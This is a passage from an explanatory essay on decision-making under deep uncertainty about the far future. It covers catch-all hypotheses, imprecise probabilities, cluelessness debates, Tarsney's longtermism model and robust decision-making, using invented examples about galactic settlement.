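The list is certainly incomplete. Suppose that everything missing from it would add up to some unknown number, which is zero on average and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. Twenty-five missing considerations, each worth one point and equally likely to favour either side, would have about this effect. The verdict is wrong only if the missing considerations add up to less than −3. If *m* is the expected total and *s* the standard deviation, the chance that the verdict is right is

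Φ(*m* / *s*) = Φ(3 / 5) ≈ 0.73

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its average.

The defender is still more likely to win, but someone who had looked only at the table might have put the chance well above 73 percent. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the verdict would be right about 98 percent of the time, and with one of 50, only about 52 percent. When people have argued about a subject for centuries, the list probably includes most of the important considerations. But hardly anybody has written about wars between galaxies, so the considerations missing from the table may well outweigh those in it.

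The missing considerations may favour one side on average. Karnofsky suggests that expert opinion is often a good guide to which side that will be. If they averaged −2, favouring the attacker, the verdict for the defender would be right only 58 percent of the time. The EA Forum readers' suggestions of cloaking, wormholes and overwhelming numbers mostly help the attacker. This might be evidence that the missing considerations do too, but it is weak because people who disagree with an argument tend to look for points against it.

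### Crucial considerations

A wormhole would remove the row about old information from the table, not just add a few negative points. Without that row's four points, the total would be −1. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls something a crucial consideration if taking it into account would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts. He compares this to a hiker who carefully works out how much water to carry and which way to walk, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes all the reasoning about direction useless.

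One crucial consideration may be followed by another that reverses its conclusion. Bostrom calls such a series a deliberation ladder, and his example is whether to fund Drexler's nanotechnology. We should fund it because it could cure diseases, except that it could also produce terrible weapons, so perhaps we should not. But if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will develop it, so perhaps we should fund it. But if the responsible people are already ahead, more money would only leave less time to prepare. Bostrom continues for several more steps and sees no reason to think he has reached the end.

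He suspects these reversals are most common when people try to improve the whole future. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and learned what works, but nobody has had that kind of feedback about the next billion years.

The practical advice drawn from the war argument also depends on a chain of inferences. If defenders have the advantage, whoever settles a galaxy first can keep it, and Millidge infers that young civilisations should expand early. But only civilisations that have spread out have this advantage, and everyone we know of lives on one planet with a predictable orbit. Perhaps the first priority should be to get some people into habitats on random orbits, which Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly do within 1,000 years.

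He sees little urgency, because nobody has destroyed the Earth in the past billion years. Laplace's rule would put the chance of an attack in the next thousand years at about one in a million. The next step on the ladder weakens this argument. Everyone who asks the question will find that their own planet has survived, because otherwise they would not be there to ask. Ord and colleagues report that an American accelerator ran for five years before Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed the same gap in its safety case, which relied partly on the survival of the Earth and the Moon.

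Tegmark and Bostrom repaired that safety case. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. A similar argument might limit the risk from hostile aliens, but it would depend on estimates of when habitable planets formed and on disputed rules for reasoning about one's own existence.

Bostrom has no complete answer to considerations that nobody has discovered yet. He suggests avoiding irreversible steps, looking for what is missing, and changing one's mind less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, since another may follow. Sending self-copying probes to other galaxies would be much harder to reverse than moving a few habitats onto random orbits. Delaying the launch by a century to think would put very little of the universe out of reach. The loss could be much larger if somebody else is already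 on the way, because on Millidge's argument a latecomer would probably never be able to take galaxies that others had reached first.

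## How should possibilities nobody has thought of be counted?

A forecaster can give a credence to the possibility that a rival is already on its way to other galaxies, because people have thought of it. It is harder to choose a credence for everything nobody has thought of. Philosophers use the term **catch-all hypothesis** for the claim that the truth is not among the possibilities considered. This hypothesis is hard to handle in Bayesian reasoning, the standard method of revising credences in light of evidence, because nobody can say what it predicts.

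### What evidence can't settle

Suppose a physicist in the 1860s wonders what heats the Sun. He gives a probability of 0.5 to slow contraction, 0.3 to meteors that keep falling in (an idea Thomson favoured in the 1850s), and the remaining 0.2 to a catch-all, that the heat comes from something else. Geologists then report that the Earth looks hundreds of millions of years old. If contraction heats the Sun, the geologists must be mistaken, and the physicist puts the chance that they would report this anyway at 0.2. If meteors heat it, he puts the chance of such a report at 0.1. These probabilities are all invented.

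Bayes's theorem gives the new probability of a hypothesis *H* after evidence *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E*)

The numerator is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for contraction and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for meteors, so the ratio of their probabilities given the evidence is 10 to 3. To get the probabilities themselves, the physicist has to divide each numerator by P(*E*), the overall chance of the report. P(*E*) is 0.13 + 0.2*x*, where *x* is the chance of the report if something else heats the Sun.

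| *x* | Contraction | Meteors | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 13% | 43% |
| 1 | 30% | 9% | 61% |

He cannot calculate *x*, because it depends on what the something else is. Nuclear fusion would make an old Earth likely, but an unknown fuel no better than coal would rule it out.

The catch-all matters much less when a hypothesis makes an exact prediction that turns out to be right. The count of neutrinos from the Sun is an example, because an unspecified source of heat would be unlikely to produce the number that fusion predicts. If that count had a 90 percent chance under fusion and a 1 percent chance under the alternatives, known and unknown, a physicist who started with 50 percent credence in fusion would end with about 99 percent. Nobody can collect evidence like this about what people will choose in the year one million.

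### Setting some probability aside

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony recommended that scientists reserve a substantial probability for the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the theories they have listed is true. Bayes's theorem updates a probability by multiplying it by another number, so a probability of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. A physicist who was certain that either contraction or meteors heated the Sun could never come to believe in fusion.

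When somebody thinks of fusion, the physicist can take its starting probability out of the reserve, perhaps 0.15 of the 0.2. The philosopher John Earman pointed out that later theories then start with less and less. If the physicist instead gives each new theory half of what is left of the 0.2, the tenth starts with a probability of about 0.0002, only because people thought of it late.

The size of the reserve is also hard to choose. The history of unconceived scientific theories suggests a large one for fundamental physics, but the count of past surprises depends on which cases one includes. Ord and colleagues face the same difficulty when they allow for a flawed argument, because they need a probability that the conclusion holds if the argument fails.

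In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all makes sense as something a person believes. To have a credence in "all other ways the world might be", a person would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, including those nobody can describe. They prefer a more modest reserve of credence for possibilities that a person suspects she has left out. This seems right for the physicist, who could reasonably suspect an unknown source of heat without having a view about every way the universe could be.

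### Learning of a new possibility

Philosophers call it **awareness growth** when a person considers a possibility for the first time. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone deciding whether to rent or buy a home who has thought only about whether the landlord will raise the rent. She may realise that the landlord could sell the flat, which adds a possibility to her list. She may also realise that interest rates matter, which splits each existing possibility into more specific ones.

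Reserving some probability for possibilities nobody has thought of doesn't help when a forecast overlooks a distinction within a possibility it already includes. Dyson considered universes that expand forever and universes that collapse, and there was no third kind to reserve probability for. But he had not separated universes whose expansion keeps speeding up from those where it slows down, and his plan for endless life fails if the expansion keeps speeding up.

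One proposed rule for awareness growth is to keep the old probability ratios. If contraction was 5/3 as likely as meteors before the physicist thought of fusion, it should still be 5/3 as likely afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule. The rule could fail in the rented flat example, because thinking about a sale might remind the tenant that the landlord is short of money, which also makes a rent increase more likely.

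Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can often predict that they will become aware of new possibilities, though not which ones. In the 1920s Australians released a moth to destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and it worked. Other animals they introduced to control pests were less successful. Someone planning to release a new species today can therefore expect surprises without being able to name them. Steele and Stefánsson make a similar point about solar radiation management, the proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. A forecaster can likewise expect more surprises from the settlement of other stars than from next year's eclipses, and should be less confident in forecasts about settlement.

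### Ranges instead of single numbers

The physicist could decline to choose a value for *x* and say only that the probability of contraction is between 30 and 77 percent. Philosophers call this an **imprecise probability**. He has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and each fills in the unknown numbers differently. If he is also unsure whether the reserve should be 0.05 or 0.5, and keeps contraction and meteors in the same starting ratio, the range widens to between 11 and 77 percent.

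A range still supports some decisions. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if contraction is right, and the physicist's range is 30 to 77 percent. He should buy the ticket for £20, because it is worth at least £30 on every distribution in his set, and he should refuse to pay £80, because it is worth at most £77. At £50, the ticket is worth more than its price on some distributions and less on others. The usual rule for imprecise probabilities ranks one option above another only if its expected value is higher on every distribution in the set, so it does not rank buying against not buying at that price.

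A range reflects ignorance better than a made-up precise number. But a range that reflects our ignorance about the distant future may be too wide for us to rank any of the important choices.

### Can anyone tell which actions are good?

In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness about the consequences of an action. She calls the first kind simple cluelessness. For example, helping somebody across the road might delay a driver and change which child he later conceives. That could lead to the birth of a tyrant or just as easily prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel out and don't affect whether to help.

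In complex cluelessness, there are definite reasons for and against an action, and they do not mirror each other. For example, paying for mosquito nets saves children from malaria, but it may also change the size of the population for centuries, which could be good for some reasons and bad for quite different ones. Nobody knows how to weigh these long-term effects, and they might matter more than the lives saved at the start.

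DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the problem to consequences that nobody has imagined. He is writing about impartial altruism, which gives equal weight to everyone's welfare, however far away or far in the future they are. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideally informed version of ourselves would find its total consequences better.
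2. If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no such reason, and the two actions are incomparable.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences is that vague for every pair of actions, at least partly because there are so many possibilities we are unaware of.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni thinks people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, because those reasons don't depend on adding up consequences across the universe.

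The most natural reply is that the unknown consequences cancel out, as in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni, who attributes versions of this reply to the philosopher William MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares, answers that discovering one new consequence should change what we expect of the undiscovered ones, so an exact balance is implausible. In the invented scores for a war between galaxies, the missing considerations averaged zero and the verdict for the defender had a 73 percent chance of being right. If any average from −5 to +5 were equally defensible, that chance could be anywhere from 34 to 95 percent.

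Another reply is that the argument proves too much. Halstead, in a 2019 comment on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, wrote that similar reasoning would make him clueless about his own interests, yet he would not be "wandering blindly into the road" outside his hotel. DiGiovanni answers such objections by saying that we understand some everyday problems well, or have a long record of success with them, but have neither advantage with the total consequences of our actions. This distinction is fair, though it gives Halstead only a self-interested reason to watch for traffic.

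*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a question can be difficult without being hopeless, and that it is "wildly premature" to conclude that nobody can form a reasonable judgement. The objection is strongest against the third premise, which covers every pair of actions, because it is much easier to show that some plans for the far future are incomparable than to show that all of them are. DiGiovanni still thinks inquiry should continue. He suggests, for example, testing which forecasting methods hold up in fields where people have often discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions.

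*A case for ignoring unawareness* offers a more practical response. It argues that if DiGiovanni is right, we have no reason to choose one action over another, so we lose nothing by assuming he is wrong. The argument works only if all our reasons for acting are impartial. Someone who also cares about keeping promises would lose something by breaking one for a benefit in the year one million that nobody can really estimate.

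### Seventy-six replies

In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for criticisms of the argument and received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The philosopher Elliott Thornley won with an essay that accepted ranges of probability but argued that they still rule out some actions.

His argument relies on a coin toss. Suppose the probability that a certain claim is true could be anything from 10 to 90 percent. One charity does 100 units of good if the claim is true and none otherwise, a second does 100 units only if it is false, and a third does 40 units either way. Neither of the first two is expected to do more good than the third at every probability in the range. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two has an expected value of 50 units whatever the probability is, which is more than the third charity's 40. So there is an impartial reason not to choose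 the third charity.

One of the runners-up, Magnus Vinding, proposed degrees of preference. Under the usual rule, a single dissenting distribution is enough to make two actions incomparable, even if thousands of others agree. Vinding's example of an alternative is to compare the middles of the two ranges of expected value:

(*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (*h*₁ + *h*₂)

Here *m* is the midpoint of an action's range and *h* is half the range's width. An action worth between −2 and 10 has *m* = 4 and *h* = 6. Its score against an action worth between −1 and 1 is 4/7, or about 0.57, which is a moderate preference for the first action.

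Aldred and Tremlett report that the minds of the judges, who included DiGiovanni, "have not been significantly changed". According to *Results*, one judge objected to Thornley's argument because an action can pass his test by being the best on one distribution even if it is terrible on another. A judge also doubted that Vinding's formula would help in practice, because the edges of the ranges are "hopelessly fuzzy". This is a serious problem for the formula, which uses only the edges. It is also a problem for DiGiovanni, because whether two actions are incomparable can depend on how far the ranges extend.

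Thornley's argument refutes the claim that no impartial preference is ever justified, if people may choose at random. But it is much more useful for ruling out a few bad options than for finding a good one.

### A million dollars against extinction

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses precise probabilities to address a narrower question. In his example, a donor can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries or on preventing human extinction. The public health spending would save about 333 lives, or some 10,000 years of healthy life, which Tarsney counts as one unit of value. The spending on extinction would probably achieve nothing, but might save an enormous future.

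Tarsney measures the value of preventing extinction from the year 3022 onwards. If people settle the stars, and begin at that date, it is

EV = *p* × ∫ [*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ *n*(*st*)] e^(−*rt*) d*t*

The part in square brackets is the value that civilisation produces in year *t*. The Earth contributes *v*ₑ, and each settled star adds *v*ₛ. The number of settled stars, *n*(*st*), is the number within the distance that settlers moving at speed *s* have covered. In the long run this number grows with the cube of time.

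| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | How much the $1 million raises the chance that civilisation survives until 3022 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| *v*ₑ | Value produced on Earth each year | 600,000 units, from 6 billion healthy people |
| *v*ₛ | Value produced around each settled star each year | 30,000 units, from 300 million people |
| *s* | Average speed of settlement | 10% of the speed of light |
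| *r* | Yearly rate of events that cancel the benefit | Left open |

He chose most of these values to be unfavourable to longtermism. For *p*, he assumed that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work.

The factor e^(−*rt*) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the benefit by year *t*. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the donor saved. Or, had humanity died out, another species might have evolved or arrived to replace it, so there would have been a civilisation anyway. After either event, the donation makes no further difference.

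While settlers are still spreading through the Milky Way, the integral comes to roughly

EV ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / *r*⁴

so making *r* ten times smaller makes the donation ten thousand times more valuable. The donation beats the health programme if *r* is below 0.000135, or one event in about 7,400 years. If people never leave the solar system, the value is only about *pv*ₑ/*r*, and *r* has to be below 0.000000012, or one event in about 83 million years.

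| Cancelling events | Value if people settle the stars | Value if they never do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 per 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 per 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 per million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 per 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The table shows how much depends on whether physics and engineering allow settlement. The ships' exact speed matters less. If dust limited ships to 1 percent of the speed of light, the threshold for *r* would fall from 0.000135 to about 0.000024. At 80 percent it would rise to about 0.00064. Dark energy hardly matters unless civilisation is extremely stable. With one cancelling event per 100,000 years, 99 percent of the value arrives within roughly the first million years, long before the expansion of the universe makes much difference.

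Undiscovered physics could raise or lower the result. Tarsney assumes that nobody can travel faster than light and that life can't last forever, and notes that dropping such assumptions would generally increase the value at stake. But *r* also has to cover dangers that nobody has discovered. He points out that a hundred years ago, people could hardly have imagined most of today's worst risks.

### Betting on very small probabilities

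Nobody knows *r*, and averaging over the uncertainty favours the donation. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be one event per 100 years or one per 100,000. The donor should average the donation's value at each rate. At the lower rate it is worth 33,000, so the average is over 16,000. Averaging the rates instead would give about one event per 200 years, at which the donation is worth practically nothing.

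Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to go below one in a thousand for either the chance of settling the stars or the chance that, if they are settled, cancelling events happen at most once per million years. Multiplying these two minimums gives one in a million, and a millionth of 47 million units is 47, so the donation wins comfortably. But this result depends on a chance of only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ that such a future comes about and the donor's money made the difference.

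Many people doubt that anyone should act on probabilities this small, even when the stakes are large enough to make the expected value high. Philosophers call the willingness to act in such cases fanaticism. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives if we simply maximise expected value, but may depend on fanaticism if we start from pessimistic views about the future.

The case for the donation does not depend on fanaticism if the cautious inputs are much too low. Suppose $1 million lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion, and the solar system one day produces a hundred times as much value as the Earth does now. These inputs are also guesses, but with them the donation comes out ahead even if no other stars are settled, as long as *r* is below 0.006 a year.

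People can also disagree enormously about the small credences. Tarsney considered a one in a million chance that settlers would surround stars with Dyson swarms running vast numbers of happy simulated minds. An anonymous reviewer suggested the probability might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney found that overconfident, which seems right because Dyson swarms break no known law of physics. But when a model multiplies credences like these by astronomical values, the choice of credence determines the result.

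The model also assumes that a surviving civilisation is good on balance. Tarsney recognises that it might drift between good and terrible institutions, leaving its expected value close to zero. He doubts this because the good and the bad would have to match almost exactly. That answer is reasonable for someone who uses precise probabilities, but it is weaker against DiGiovanni, who would say that the value has no definite sign. If *v*ₛ could defensibly be either positive or negative, a larger future widens the range of defensible values in both directions. Tarsney suspects that the case for longtermism may be harder to make in frameworks that allow for imprecise probabilities or unawareness.

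### Plans that don't need agreed odds

Some planners avoid relying on a single set of probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method called **robust decision-making** and applied it to long-term policy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners who use it look for a plan that does acceptably well in many futures, even if it is not the best for any of them.

Analysts start with a proposed plan and simulate how it would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures. They look for what the failures have in common, such as low rainfall combined with rapid population growth. Then they change the plan, often by adding a signal for when to switch to a different approach, and test it again. Decision-makers consider probabilities at the end, when they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for another plan to be preferable.

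A common way to score a plan is by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available plan would have. The invented scores below apply this to deciding when to launch self-copying probes at other galaxies.

| Plan | Nobody else is out there | A rival is on its way | The probes have a dangerous fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait a century | 0 | 60 | 0 |
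| Build and test probes, but launch only if astronomers see a rival | 1 | 10 | 5 |

The last plan's regret never exceeds 10, so it looks best to somebody who has no idea how likely each future is. Reliable probabilities could change that. If a rival were 10 percent likely and a fault 1 percent likely, launching at once would have an expected regret of 1, compared with about 1.9 for the cautious plan. If a fault were 5 percent likely instead, the cautious plan would be better, with an expected regret of 2.1 compared with 5 for launching at once.

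Robust decision-making does not solve the catch-all problem, because analysts can test a plan only against futures that they or their computers describe. They also have to decide which futures are too far-fetched to include, which takes a rough judgement of probability. For example, if they included a future in which any delay destroyed the universe, launching at once might look like the safest plan.

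Planners can partly protect against unknown causes by preparing for their effects. A space habitat with two years of stored food can survive a one-year interruption in its supplies, even if the cause is something nobody has imagined. A second habitat in a different orbit protects against many kinds of local disaster. Neither would help against an unknown process that affected every habitat at once.

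### What "we don't know" permits

People can also use ignorance as an excuse. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord says the best short answer to when transformative AI will arrive is "We don't know". His median date is 2038, with an 80 percent range from about three years away to more than a hundred. He worries that a government minister who hears "We don't know" will take it as permission to assume whatever is convenient, which usually means carrying on as before.

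Ord compares the situation to a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, and others think it is ten years away or more. The town should prepare for both. It needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, because there would be no time to build anything. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption comes later.

This resembles robust decision-making, although Ord lists choosing a plan to minimise regret among the common mistakes. He mainly means people who avoid long projects because they would feel foolish if AI made the work pointless. The chance that AI arrives first might halve the expected value of a five-year project, but the project would still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a short one. Ord would have different people prepare for different arrival dates, so that somebody is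 working on each date that experts find credible.

His advice only partly applies to radical futures. The townspeople don't know when the volcano will erupt, but they know that an eruption would be bad and that evacuation would help, so they can divide their effort between the two dates. By contrast, people may not know whether launching probes to other galaxies would do good or harm. Launching half as many would be a poor compromise, because the probes copy themselves.
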